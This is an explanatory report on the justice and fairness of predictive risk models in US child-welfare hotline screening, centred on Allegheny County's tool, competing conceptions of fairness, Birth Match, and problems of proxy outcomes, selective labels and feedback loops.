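# Justice and Fairness in Child-Welfare Risk Tools: From Stated Principle to Practice

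## How child-welfare agencies screen reports, and where risk tools come in

In the United States, state and county child-welfare agencies take reports of child abuse and neglect, investigate some of them, and in the most serious cases bring a family before a court that can remove the child from home. Since about 2015, some of these agencies have used predictive risk models, statistical models that score a child or family from administrative records, to help staff decide which reports to investigate. The most studied is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST, or the Allegheny tool), in use since August 2016 at the hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Whether such a tool is just depends a good deal on the process around it, because a score affects a family only through the decision someone makes with it.

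Agencies call a report alleging neglect or abuse a referral. They screen it in by sending it for investigation, or screen it out by closing it without one. Some states also send milder cases to an "alternative response", which offers services without making a finding about maltreatment. In fiscal year 2024 agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals and screened in 47.1% of them, according to federal figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), and they found 532,228 children to be victims. Neglect made up 65.4% of the maltreatment, and 170,955 children entered foster care that year, according to the Child Welfare League of America's fact sheet *The Nation's Children* (2026). Some of these figures count referrals and others count children, and one referral can name several children, so dividing one figure by another gives only a rough idea of a family's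 odds of reaching the next stage.

### The path of a referral

Suppose a school nurse in Pittsburgh calls the hotline about a pupil who keeps arriving hungry and unwashed. State staff first decide what kind of referral this is. If the nurse had alleged abuse as Pennsylvania law defines it, staff would label the call Child Protective Services (CPS), and the county would have to investigate. The Pennsylvania Department of Human Services counted 39,486 abuse reports in 2025, of which investigators substantiated 11.6%, meaning they formally found maltreatment. An abuse investigation can also put a perpetrator's name on a state registry (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

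A report of a hungry, unwashed child is more likely to fall under General Protective Services (GPS), the category for referrals that mostly allege neglect. The law lets the county choose whether to investigate GPS referrals, and the Allegheny tool informs only this choice. The software also scores abuse referrals, but screeners don't need those scores because they must screen in every abuse referral.

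Most referrals are GPS referrals. Pennsylvania had 176,496 of them in 2024, compared with 41,070 abuse reports, according to Child Welfare Monitor. The best account for Allegheny County is *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), which is also the source for most of what follows on the county's process. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract and still work with the county.) GPS makes up 85% of the referrals in the paper's data, though the true share is probably lower, since the data go back to 2010 for GPS and only to 2015 for abuse. Inadequate physical care appears in 29% of the GPS referrals, a caregiver's substance abuse in 21%, and a missing or inadequate home in 11%. The category also overlaps with abuse, since 9% of GPS referrals include an allegation of physical maltreatment.

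The nurse's call reaches a county call screener, who checks the details, looks up the family's records and recommends screening the referral in or out. A supervisor reviews and approves the recommendation. If they screen the referral out, the family is spared an official inquiry into its home life, but a child in danger stays in the home without help from the agency, at least until someone calls again.

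If they screen it in, a different worker, an investigator based in a regional office, takes over. The investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, may gather medical information, and has 60 days from the report to finish. The investigator and a supervisor then decide whether to open a case. An open case can mean monitoring by a social worker, or services that may be voluntary or mandatory for the family. Removal, which means taking a child from home into foster care, requires a court order. A court grants one when there are imminent and unresolved concerns for the child's safety, and it can do so during the investigation or at any time after a case opens. According to CWLA, the national average time in foster care was 24.2 months in 2024.

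Rittenhouse and colleagues report average rates for GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, a period that covers time both before and after the tool was introduced. At those rates, screeners would send 444 of every 1,000 referrals to investigation and close the other 556. In 54 of the 1,000, at least one child would enter foster care within three months. About 41 of those 54 would come from the investigated referrals (9.2% of 444) and about 13 from referrals that screeners had closed, presumably after a second report. About 400 families would be investigated and keep their children at home for at least those three months.

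Not all 400 should be counted as mistakes, because an investigation can bring help with housing, treatment or child care even when it ends without a formal finding against the family. CWLA counts 583,698 children who received services in 2024 without a finding of maltreatment, and 296,738 who received them with one. But a family may also experience the visit as a threat. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the burdens and benefits of an investigation, or how these differ by race. That gap matters because judging whether screening is fair requires some view of whether an investigation is a burden or a benefit.

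### Judgement, checklists and models

Until August 2016, Allegheny County's screeners relied on professional judgement alone. The county expected them to check records on everyone named in a referral, including past foster-care placements and adult arrests, but it gave them little guidance on how to interpret the records and could not check whether they had looked. Screeners and supervisors told Rittenhouse and colleagues that they went mainly by the child's age and the allegation. Screeners also learned almost nothing from experience, because nobody told them what happened to the families they had screened in or out, except in rare cases of a death or near-death.

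According to a research brief from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), this arrangement made screening inconsistent, with screeners sending almost half of the lowest-risk cases to investigation and closing one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here presumably means the score the model would have given, calculated afterwards. If so, the figures show that screeners and the model disagreed, but they are evidence of human error only to the extent that one already trusts the model.

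Manual checklists are the most common alternative. A worker answers a fixed set of questions about the family, each answer carries a preset weight, and the total places the family in a risk class. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) notes that agencies have used such checklists for decades. The best known is Structured Decision Making (SDM), and about two-thirds of states use some version of its risk tool. The county's brief lists the usual complaints: checklists leave things out because they have to be short enough for a busy worker to finish, some questions call for subjective answers, workers make errors in filling them in, and almost no agency has tested its checklist on local families.

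A predictive risk model scores a referral without the worker filling in a form. Its builders take several years of past referrals, attach to each one whatever the agency's databases held about the family at the time, and record whether some later event, such as the child's removal from home, took place. A statistical procedure then finds the weights that best predict the event. When a new referral arrives, software pulls the same items from the databases and applies the weights. The model can draw on hundreds of items, where a checklist might have a dozen or two. It cannot use anything that nobody recorded, which includes most of what a caller says about the present incident.

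The county's brief describes a 2018 California study, with Putnam-Hornstein as first author, that tested a trial model against a checklist, the SDM family risk assessment. The researchers compared the 7% of children whom the model ranked as riskiest with an equally large group whom the checklist ranked as riskiest.

| What happened to the children later | Model's top group | SDM's top group |
|---|---|---|
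| Foster care | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Three further referrals | 29.5% | 12.7% |
| A substantiated allegation | 33.0% | 12.8% |

The gaps are large, but the trial model probably had an advantage on two of the three rows because the researchers had based it closely on the Allegheny model, which at that time predicted removals and repeat referrals. Every row also measures an action by the agency or a caller, which is not quite the same as harm to a child.

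In practice, agencies mix the three approaches. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months inside a midwestern agency for *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*. They found four scoring tools in daily use, for matters such as the stability of foster placements and the risk of sex trafficking. Caseworkers exercised their own discretion around all four. Allegheny County likewise kept its screeners and supervisors and gave them a score to consult.

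### How the Allegheny tool works

After reading the allegations and the family's history, the screener runs the tool. It draws on records about the alleged victim, other children in the home, parents, other household members and the alleged perpetrator. These records cover earlier referrals, other dealings with child protection, the courts, the jail and other county systems, and details from the child's birth record. The developers fitted the first version to nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with 800 items of data available for each. They left race out as a predictor, although screeners can often learn a child's race from the caller or the linked records.

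For each child in the home, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county screens the referral in. The first version also predicted repeat referrals, but the developers dropped that outcome because people can report a family repeatedly for reasons other than serious maltreatment. They have revised the model several times since, and Rittenhouse and colleagues treat the third version, which went live in July 2019, as the latest.

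The tool predicts removal, but the county's public web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, states that the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". Caseworkers and a judge decide whether to remove a child. Removal often follows harm, but some harmed children stay at home, and some removals may be errors.

The software converts the probabilities into scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest), and the screener sees a single number, the highest score of any child in the household. If a toddler scores 9 and an older half-sister with a longer record scores 16, the referral shows 16. At the two ends of the scale the screener sees no number at all, only a notice that a protocol applies:

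- The high-risk protocol covers referrals with a score of 18 to 20 and at least one child under 16. The default is to screen in, and only a supervisor can override it.
- The low-risk protocol covers referrals with a score of 1 to 12 where every child is at least 7. The default is to screen out, and a screener can depart from it without a supervisor's approval.

The low-risk rule is the newer of the two. The county introduced it in November 2018, at first only for low-scoring households with no child under 12, and it applied to about 4% of referrals. The county widened the rule to its present form in October 2019. There is no default for families whose scores fall between the two protocols, or for low-scoring families with a younger child. In those cases, the screener weighs the score along with the other information. According to the county's brief, supervisors regularly override the defaults.

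The score is used only at the hotline. Investigators and caseworkers never see it, so it should not directly influence their findings or a decision to seek removal, though it partly determines which families they meet.

### How many agencies use such models

*Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, a March 2026 issue brief from the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF), reports that most American agencies still depend on manual tools. Stapleton and colleagues found that by 2021, agencies in at least seven states (Pennsylvania, New York, Florida, Washington, Oregon, Colorado and California) were using or deploying predictive models. Many agencies had already dropped models from private companies because of high error rates and secrecy about how the models worked, and Oregon has since halted its own. Allegheny County's 2024 brief lists Los Angeles County and three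 Colorado counties (Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas) among the places with similar decision aids.

The federal government is now trying to spread these tools. In August 2026 ACF awarded $6 million for pilots in ten jurisdictions: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each receives roughly $600,000 for a three-year project due to start on 30 September, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, which also reports that only a handful of agencies have adopted the technology so far. The grants come with conditions on oversight and evaluation. Some pilots will apply models to foster placements or caseworkers' paperwork rather than to hotlines. ACF says counties have tested promising uses that it wants to extend to whole states, so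 the record of a single Pennsylvania county is now relevant to decisions in other states.

### Who the system reaches

In the United States, 53% of Black children, 32% of Latino children and 28% of White children have contact with child protection before adulthood, according to figures in *What kind of "poverty" predicts CPS contact*. National estimates cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues show that Black children are 88% more likely than White children to undergo an investigation during childhood and more than twice as likely to enter foster care by age 18.

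In Allegheny County, about half of all referrals involve a Black child, while 13.5% of the population is Black. The comparison is slightly inexact because the population figure includes adults and a referral counts if any one child on it is Black, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. The gap comes from who gets reported, before a screener or a model is involved.

Researchers disagree about what causes these gaps. One view is that Black children face more maltreatment because their families face more poverty, and some studies find that the gaps shrink or reverse after adjustment for income. Substantiation rates fit this view. In 2019, investigators found that 13.8 of every 1,000 Black children were victims, compared with 7.8 of every 1,000 White children, a ratio close to the one for investigations. But investigators are part of the child-welfare system, so their findings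 cannot rule out bias in it.

Before the county adopted the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving a White child, and differences in need do not seem to explain the whole gap. Among referrals with the same risk score, 6 points of it remained. Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated the unwarranted disparity, meaning the gap between Black and White children with the same potential for future maltreatment, at 8.8 to 10.5 points. They had to use foster-care placement within six months among children left at home as a proxy for that potential, so the estimate depends partly on later decisions by the same agency.

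In Michigan, Baron and colleagues found that calls involving Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls involving White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They attributed at most 19% of that disparity to call screeners. If Michigan is typical, a hotline tool that made screening perfectly even-handed would still leave at least four-fifths of the disparity in place.

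## Deciding what justice should require of the tool

A hotline tool that treated Black and White families exactly alike would be just on one view, but on another it would only slightly improve an unjust system. Designers have to take a position on this before choosing what to predict or how to test for bias, and they often do so without noticing.

Keddell (2019), in *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection*, distinguishes two meanings of fairness in a tool. Statistical fairness concerns the data and whether a model is equally accurate for different groups. Social justice is broader and includes rights, due process and whether a tool deepens existing inequalities of race, class or gender. Keddell, a social work researcher in New Zealand, treats the two as connected because skewed data lead to unwarranted intrusions on families. But improving statistical fairness does not always make a tool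 more just, and can make it less so.

### Five starting points

Equal treatment of groups is the easiest conception of justice to compute. A county can check whether Black and White children with the same score are removed at the same rate, or whether the tool wrongly flags the same share of each group. But these checks use the same kind of records as the model. Keddell cites research on detained American youths in which 86% of the White youths and 83% of the African American youths said they had suffered abuse. Courts had records of abuse for 12% of the White youths and 19% of the African American youths. A model that predicted court records would rate the African American youths as higher risk, and checking its predictions against those records would not reveal a problem.

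Someone who cares more about the distribution of harms and benefits would count what investigations do to families. Suppose a needed investigation does a family *b* units of good, a needless one does *h* units of harm, and a share *p* of flagged families need one. Flagging then does more good than harm if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*. Keddell cites a New Zealand model for which 25% of the people in the top tenth of risk were true positives. At that rate, a needed investigation would have to do more than three times as much good as a needless one does harm. Nobody has good estimates of *b* or *h*, and both depend on what the agency does next, since an offer of better housing affects a family differently from an inquiry into abuse. The total also doesn't show who is harmed, since it would be the same if needless investigations fell mostly on a few poor neighbourhoods.

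Fair procedure means giving people reasons, hearing their side and judging them as individuals. A county could count how many families receive an explanation, or measure how consistently screeners treat similar referrals, though a family may not understand the explanation it receives. A deeper difficulty is that a risk score rests on a family's resemblance to other families. Keddell argues that this is hard to reconcile with due process, and gives an example in which greater accuracy would have made the procedure less fair. Child-welfare officials in Chicago dropped a tool that predicted deaths and serious injuries after it put 4,000 children at a 90% or higher risk and missed some who did come to serious harm. One proposed remedy was to stop deleting records of unsubstantiated allegations, because the model could not learn from cases that were no longer in the data. But some states delete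 those records so that an unfounded allegation does not count against a family later.

To measure family ties and culture, a designer could count how many removed children live with relatives, stay with their siblings or remain in their own community, but these counts leave out whom a child is attached to. Predictive models tend to register relatives as sources of risk. The Allegheny tool uses records about other people in the household, so an uncle with a jail record who moves in to help could raise the score, while his help would probably not appear in any database. Standards of good parenting also carry cultural assumptions. Keddell cites a study which found that parenting assessments used with First Nations families relied on European ideas of family and had not been calibrated on Indigenous populations.

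Repair of past wrongs is the hardest aim to express as a formula. A county could track whether the racial gap in investigations narrows, but the gap would also narrow if the agency stopped protecting Black children who needed protection, which Keddell considers an equally poor outcome. The county could instead set a higher threshold for a group it has investigated too readily. Explicit racial thresholds would often break American discrimination law, as Green (2021) points out in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* about defendants awaiting trial. Some of the repair people want can't be expressed in numbers. Keddell describes Indigenous movements that want control over data about their own people, which no threshold would give them.

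### Formal and substantive fairness

Green mainly criticizes what he calls formal algorithmic fairness, which judges a tool by its inputs and outputs at a single decision point. The field's best-known result belongs to this approach. It shows that when groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, an imperfect model cannot have both equal error rates across groups and scores that mean the same thing in each. Researchers have mostly responded by choosing one measure or trading them off. Green thinks both responses start too late, after the analysis has already been limited to a single decision point.

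His argument is clearest for a tool that makes no mistakes. Suppose that 20% of the Black children and 10% of the White children reported to a hotline would suffer maltreatment, and that the tool flags exactly those children. It passes both kinds of test because it makes no errors in either group. An agency that follows it will also investigate reported Black families at twice the rate of reported White families. If the difference in maltreatment comes from poverty and discrimination, the agency is adding investigations to the disadvantages these families already have, even though its tool counts as fair.

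Green developed this argument for pretrial detention, where a high score can put someone in jail. It is weaker in child welfare, because the flagged children in the example are in real danger and would be worse off if the agency ignored them. But Green does not propose ignoring accurate predictions. His alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, widens the analysis to what comes before and after the decision. The relational response is to reduce the disparities that feed into a decision, and the structural response is to reduce the harm that an unfavourable decision does.

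In practice this means going through three steps:

1. Work out whether the disparities reflect social hierarchy, and whether the decisions make it worse.
2. Look for relational and structural reforms.
3. Ask whether an algorithm would help with those reforms, and accept that it may not.

Green names child welfare as a field for this method but does not apply it there in detail. A relational reform might be to give rent support to families who would otherwise be investigated for inadequate housing. A structural reform might be to respond to a high score with child care or drug treatment, and reserve investigations for allegations that need them. An algorithm could perhaps find families who qualify for benefits but do not receive them.

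The method is of limited use to the person running a hotline, who has no power over the housing budget and still has to decide about tonight's referrals. It is more useful to the county officials who decide whether to buy a model.

### Looking for justice in New York's rules

Keddell and Green both bring in a standard of justice from outside the agency, but Rodriguez, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Justice*, start with the rules the agency already follows. They do so partly because they cite research finding that child-welfare practitioners treat policy as paramount in their decisions, and so expect staff to sideline a tool built on a new interpretation of fairness, even a better one. They also draw on value sensitive design, an approach to building human values into technology. They use one of its methods, value source analysis, to look at where a project's values come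 from, and could find only one earlier use of that method.

The team collected child-welfare statutes and regulations as of 2020 from every state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and split them into sentence-length excerpts. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, gave them an initial set of themes. They then selected 379 policies from New York. Over the summer of 2021 each document went to two coders, one expert and one novice, who labelled the text by theme. The team kept 5,746 excerpts whose themes concerned the rules of the child protection process. (The paper gives the number of these themes as 15, while its appendix lists 18.)

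In 2024 the lead author spent six months reading the excerpts for ideas of justice, and three more refining the results with another senior author. For the final round, the team wrote a few search phrases for each idea and used a language model to find the 20 excerpts closest in meaning. This round illustrates the principles better than it tests them, because such a search returns 20 excerpts whether or not any fit. Some of the phrases are also an odd match for their principle. The ones for protecting children from harm were "equitable, impartial, dispassionate, objective", which describe neutrality.

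The paper announces thirteen justice principles, meaning working definitions of justice found in the rules, but its table of definitions has only twelve. A second table, of examples, also has twelve, and there "dignified experience" seems to have become "right to life" and "standards for action" to have become "ethics". The twelve, under their first names, are:

| Principle | What such rules concern | Example from New York |
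|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What officials must or may not make public | Notices in plain language, in Spanish and English |
| Well-being | A child's physical and emotional health | Foster homes must offer acceptance and kindness |
| Dignified experience | The paramount importance of life | Children keep any right to consent to their own medical care |
| Autonomy of children | Freedom to choose | A trial discharge from care needs the child's consent |
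| Proprietary rights of family relations | Family members' claims on one another | Parents keep their legal rights to seek a child's return |
| Liberty of faith | Religion in decisions | Courts appoint guardians of the child's faith where practicable |
| Relationships of care | Ties of blood, birth or association | Siblings' emotional relationship to each other |
| Protecting from exposure to harm | Avoiding harm | Interviewers coordinate to avoid questioning a child twice |
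| Standards for action | Adjudicating between all sides | Due process before a court overrides a parent |
| Fairness | Suitability to the situation | Placements must meet standards for continuity and level of care |
| Accountability | Who is responsible, and what follows failure | Parents can lose their rights, and staff their jobs |
| Equity | Attention to context | A custodian can rely on tribal law to prove custody of an Indian child |

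Several of these, including a child's faith and a bond between sisters, have no counterpart in the usual statistical measures, such as comparisons of error rates. Rodriguez and colleagues also read the rules on interviews as an admission that contact with the system itself harms children, because strangers ask them about their families and sometimes about their bodies.

From the principles they derive eight guidelines for anyone building such a tool:

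1. Define the best outcome as part of a process that strengthens a person's primary, safe relationships.
2. Publish documents about all inputs and outputs that everyone involved can understand.
3. Treat the quality of a decision as no less important than its speed or precision, and leave the person better off than before.
4. Treat rows of data as real people whose future depends on their present and not their past.
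5. Take the criteria for evaluation from state and local policy, and bring in other disciplines where the criteria are qualitative.
6. Examine real-world outcomes before quantitative strengths.
7. Temper the system's tendency towards "type II errors" while still protecting the most vulnerable.
8. Accept the burden of proving that the tool's output is the least harmful course of action.

An outsider could check the second guideline fairly easily. The fourth, taken literally, would rule out the Allegheny tool and every model like it, because they all predict from past records. The seventh uses "type II error" ambiguously. If the starting assumption is that no maltreatment has occurred, a type II error is a missed case of maltreatment, but the surrounding argument is about needless intervention, which would be a type I error. A designer who followed the textbook meaning would move the threshold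 in the opposite direction from the one the argument seems to support.

The guidelines can also conflict. Keeping a child with a parent may preserve the child's closest relationship but leave the child in danger. Rodriguez and colleagues want developers to account for all the principles and to state explicitly how they prioritise them. They leave the method for settling conflicts to future research.

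### Birth Match

Their worked example is Birth Match, which flags newborns whose parents have a serious history with child protection. They call it an AI tool, though it is often little more than a comparison of names. Michigan began it after a week in 2000 in which one Detroit baby died and another was severely beaten. Both had a parent who had already lost parental rights to other children. Cohen, who supports the practice, reports in *Protecting new babies born to maltreaters* that five states were using it by May 2022: Michigan, Minnesota, Texas, Maryland and Missouri.

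New York is not on that list, though Rodriguez and colleagues include it among the users. They may mean a 2008 New York City policy under which the city investigates whenever a baby is born into a family that has a child in state-supervised care outside the home. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Protecting Newborns from Harm with Data-Sharing* reports that the city relied on caseworkers to notice pregnancies and new babies and did not match records automatically.

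Maryland Department of Human Services' *Birth Match Response Policy* (2025) sets out a more typical process. The state health department compares the parents of new babies with a list of people who, in the past ten years, lost their parental rights because of abuse or neglect, or were convicted of killing or trying to kill a child. The match produces no risk score. State staff have 48 hours to verify a match and notify the local office, which must visit the home within five days and finish its assessment within 30. If the children seem safe, the office must offer whatever services the family needs to stay together; if not, it must act at once to protect them, usually through the courts.

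Rodriguez and colleagues judge that Birth Match serves two of their principles, protecting from exposure to harm and accountability. They argue that it neglects the others, above all the proprietary rights of family relations, relationships of care, and transparency. They cite earlier research noting that the intervention changes the course of two generations' lives, and exposes a newborn to an adverse experience, to prevent an outcome that occurs in fewer than 1% of high-risk cases. Supporters stress how severe that outcome is. In federal data for 2015, babies under one died of abuse and neglect at three times the rate of older children. Babies also have few outside witnesses.

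For Maryland, at least, the verdict seems too sweeping. The state's policy explicitly aims to keep the family together, and a family can refuse entry if the worker does not suspect abuse or neglect. The policy's record on transparency is mixed. Anyone can read the exact criteria, which isn't possible with most predictive models. But if only one parent has a past termination, the worker needs that parent's written consent to tell the other parent about it, unless telling them would let them substantially reduce the risk to the child. This protects one parent's privacy but can keep the other from learning about the termination.

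New York City's version was harsher on family ties because the baby could stay at home only with an assistant commissioner's approval. Other states differ in how far back they search a parent's history. Texas looks back two years, while Michigan and Minnesota match all available records. Missouri Children's Division (2021) says the aim is to assess families before any abuse or neglect occurs, and Cohen reports that Missouri parents can decline services if the assessment raises no safety concerns. So, as with a risk score, whether Birth Match respects a family's ties depends mostly on the rules around the match.

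Figures that Cohen obtained for fiscal year 2019 give some idea of the results:

| State | Families investigated because of a match | Received services | Had a child removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 302 | 70 | 28 |
| Michigan | 484 | 49 | 24 |

The removal rates are 9% and 5%. In Allegheny County, about 9% of investigated neglect referrals led to foster care within three months, so investigators do not seem to find families with a past termination unusually dangerous. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different states and the table omits the many matched families who already had an open case. Cohen finds the low numbers discouraging but says nobody can explain them without better data and case reviews. A former Michigan official who reviewed cases there concluded that investigators were not following the agency's policy. The numbers could also mean that most of these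 parents were coping.

### What agency rules can and cannot establish

Satisfying all twelve principles would have shown only that a tool suited New York's rules as they stood in 2020, and Pennsylvania's may differ. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that they left out case law, guidance documents and federal policy. They also say future work should include people who have been through the system, whose views on justice were not part of this study.

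The more serious objection is that a rule can be unjust. One of the paper's two examples of accountability is a rule under which a court can terminate parental rights if a parent fails to meet certain obligations. If that rule expresses a principle of justice, a tool that helped the agency terminate more parents' rights could count as serving justice. Keddell mentions a New Zealand ministerial inquiry which found that cultural racism, particularly the assumption that the dominant group's way of life was superior, had caused the overrepresentation of Māori children in the welfare system. Anyone who searched that system's rules for principles would probably have found the same assumption.

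Rodriguez and colleagues concede that existing rules may embody the wrong version of a value, but they reply that a tool that strays too far from policy will probably fail unless the policy changes too. For example, they think a proposal to learn about family strengths by studying families who leave the system without a substantiated case would clash with the system's commitment to avoiding harm. This may be a fair prediction about bureaucracies, but the paper gives no case of a tool that failed for this reason, and the prediction does not show that the rules are right.

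The rules work well as a minimum. If an agency must already give notices in plain language and take account of sibling relationships, a tool that makes either harder needs a defence under almost any conception of justice.

### The ethical review in Allegheny County

Before launching its tool, Allegheny County commissioned an ethical review from the philosopher Tim Dare and the social work scholar Eileen Gambrill. Their review, *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017), builds on Dare's earlier assessment of a New Zealand model, *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* (Dare, 2013). They concluded that using the Allegheny tool was ethically appropriate "subject to the recommendations in this report".

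They reasoned mainly from harms and benefits. Screeners were already making these decisions and making mistakes, so the tool should be compared with the existing process. If the tool made fewer errors, it would stigmatise fewer families and miss fewer children in danger. Dare and Gambrill even said that *not* using the most accurate instrument raised significant ethical issues. On this point they differ sharply from Rodriguez and colleagues, who put the burden of proof on the developer.

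Their conditions mostly concern what happens around the score:

- **Staff:** experienced workers must have room for their own judgement, and training about the tool's errors and about confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what fits one's expectations.
- **Access:** only trained people who need the score should see it, and the county should have protocols for using records about relatives who are not the main concern of the call.
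- **Response:** whatever follows a high score should be supportive, effective and no more intrusive than necessary.
- **Upkeep:** the county must keep monitoring the tool, and must not use it as an excuse to cut resources.

The condition about effective help comes from medical screening, where it makes little sense to look for a disease that nobody can treat. It is demanding, but like the other conditions, it has no numerical standard, deadline or stated consequence if the county falls short.

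The claim about accuracy is also stronger than the evidence Keddell reviews. Dare and Gambrill wrote that predictive models are more accurate than any alternative and let assessors identify likely error rates. In one New Zealand hotline comparison, the model was right 66% of the time and social workers 60%. A review of several studies found that statistical tools usually did better, but that people sometimes matched or beat them, especially on complex decisions. On error rates, Gambrill had argued in a co-written 2000 paper on older risk tools that discovering the false positive rate is "almost impossible" once an agency has intervened, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. The same difficulty applies to the newer models.

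On race, Dare and Gambrill compared the Allegheny tool with predictive policing. If police stop young Black men more often, police records will show more offences by young Black men, and a model based on those records will send the police to stop them again. They thought the Allegheny tool escaped this objection because a high score leads to a closer look at the family's situation, and then to help. That holds only to the extent that investigations help families, and Keddell describes unwarranted investigations as stressful, intrusive and stigmatising.

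They also cited county data on field visits, which the rules required for children under seven so that screeners would gather more information. Screeners leaned towards screening Black children out in this age group, but towards screening them in when they were older and no visit was required. The children's ages could explain some of this difference. If the visits contributed to it, though, a visit before the screening decision might reduce the disparity without any model.

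Dare and Gambrill gave particular weight to the county's plan to score families only after someone had called. In their view, a call gives some reason to look into a family's records without consent, but the birth of a child does not. The county later used a model to score families when a child was born, in a prevention programme called Hello Baby. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) explain the appeal in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*. Maltreatment is rare even among families who meet the usual criteria for intensive home visits, so an agency has to serve many families to prevent a few cases.

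Hello Baby uses its predictions to direct preventive services, which is close to what Green's structural response would recommend, but it still drew objections. *Cutting through the spin about predictive analytics in child welfare* (2022), by NCCPR, an advocacy group that opposes these tools, reports that the county's own ethics reviewers had reservations and that a key feature of the programme failed one reviewer's test. Someone who judges the programme by consent could object to it even if every family it reached was glad of the help.

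## Choosing what to predict, and from which records

The builders of a predictive model need an outcome recorded in thousands of past cases, and nobody has such a record of harm to children. Most neglect and abuse happens at home, where the only witnesses may be the people responsible and a child too young to describe it. Adults who do see it can disagree about whether it amounts to maltreatment. The Allegheny tool's developers write in a 2019 methodology report for Allegheny County Department of Human Services that true maltreatment rates are "very difficult, if not impossible, to determine", so they predict measures that the child protection system defines.

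Such measures are proxy outcomes, recorded events that a model predicts in place of the harm. Each record exists because somebody made a decision, so a model that predicts the record also predicts the decision.

| Proxy outcome | Whose decisions create the record | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Re-referral | Teachers, doctors, relatives, neighbours and others who call the hotline | People call for many reasons, and watch some families more closely |
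| Substantiation | The investigator | Exists only after an investigation, and depends on the investigator's standards |
| Removal | Caseworkers who seek it and a judge who orders it | Some harmed children stay at home, and some removals may be errors |
| Injury or death | Whoever takes the child to hospital, and the staff who record the cause | Rare, often accidental, and absent in many cases of neglect |

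Re-referral is common, and an agency can observe it whether or not it investigated the original referral. In Allegheny County, 53% of the children whose referrals screeners closed between April 2010 and May 2016 had a new referral within two years, according to *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* by Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), most of whom helped to develop the county's screening tool. The first version of the tool had a re-referral model and a removal model, and showed the screener the higher score.

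The county dropped the re-referral model for several reasons. A single custody dispute can produce a string of calls. Black children are most overrepresented at the reporting stage, so a model that predicts reports tends to overrepresent them too. Screeners were becoming less convinced that the high-scoring cases needed investigation. When the developers compared both sets of scores with hospital injuries, the re-referral scores added nothing to the removal scores. Pennsylvania also expanded the group of people legally required to report at the end of 2014, which made older calls a poor guide to newer ones.

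Chouldechova and colleagues feared that if a tool predicted substantiation, staff who could determine that outcome might substantiate a case because of its high score. The developers preferred to predict removal partly because call screeners do not decide on removals. The developers also consider removal a good proxy for severe maltreatment.

Injuries and deaths are more direct measures of harm, and child protection staff do not create the records of them. According to a research summary from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, researchers in Larimer County, Colorado, used hospital admissions for injury to judge the effects of a screening model. But serious cases are too rare to be a good prediction target. In Allegheny County, each extra point on the 20-point scale was associated with about 0.07 more deaths and near-deaths per 1,000, so the difference between the lowest and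 highest scores would be only one or two per 1,000.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Removal records, unlike re-referral records, mostly show what happened in the cases that screeners chose to investigate. If the county closes a referral without investigating, the child will rarely enter foster care unless somebody calls again. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

The tool's first version drew on nearly 77,000 records, one for each child on each referral, but only 46,503 concerned referrals that the county had screened in. The developers fitted and tested the removal model on only those 46,503 records. The hotline then applied the model to all kinds of referrals, including the kinds that screeners used to close.

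Suppose 100 referrals look identical in the county's databases. Screeners investigate the 40 in which the caller describes something alarming, and 12 of those children enter foster care. A model fitted to those 40 gives all 100 referrals a 30% chance of removal. If investigators had visited the other 60 families, they might have found grounds to remove only 3 more children, which would make the true rate 15%. The model's estimate would then be twice the true rate. The estimate could also be too low, if screeners had been closing the more dangerous cases.

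Researchers who study bail can partly solve this problem when courts assign defendants to judges roughly at random. They use the outcomes of defendants whom lenient judges release to estimate what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done if released. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that this would work in Allegheny County, because screeners and supervisors sit together and influence one another's decisions. They instead looked at closed referrals where someone soon called again and the county then investigated. The models still performed well on these referrals in preliminary tests, but families that worry people enough to prompt a second call are probably not typical of those whose referrals get closed.

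### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a tool's scores influence the records from which later scores are calculated. For a hotline tool it could work like this:

1. A neighbour reports a family, and the county investigates.
2. The referral goes into the database, whatever the investigator finds.
3. Someone reports the family again, and the tool counts the earlier referral. (The 2018 version uses the number of referrals about a child in the past 90, 365 and 548 days.) The family presumably scores higher than a similar family that nobody has reported.
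4. The higher score makes another investigation more likely, which adds to the family's record.
5. Investigations give caseworkers more chances to find grounds for removal. When the developers refit the model to newer data, past referrals may then predict removal even better than before.

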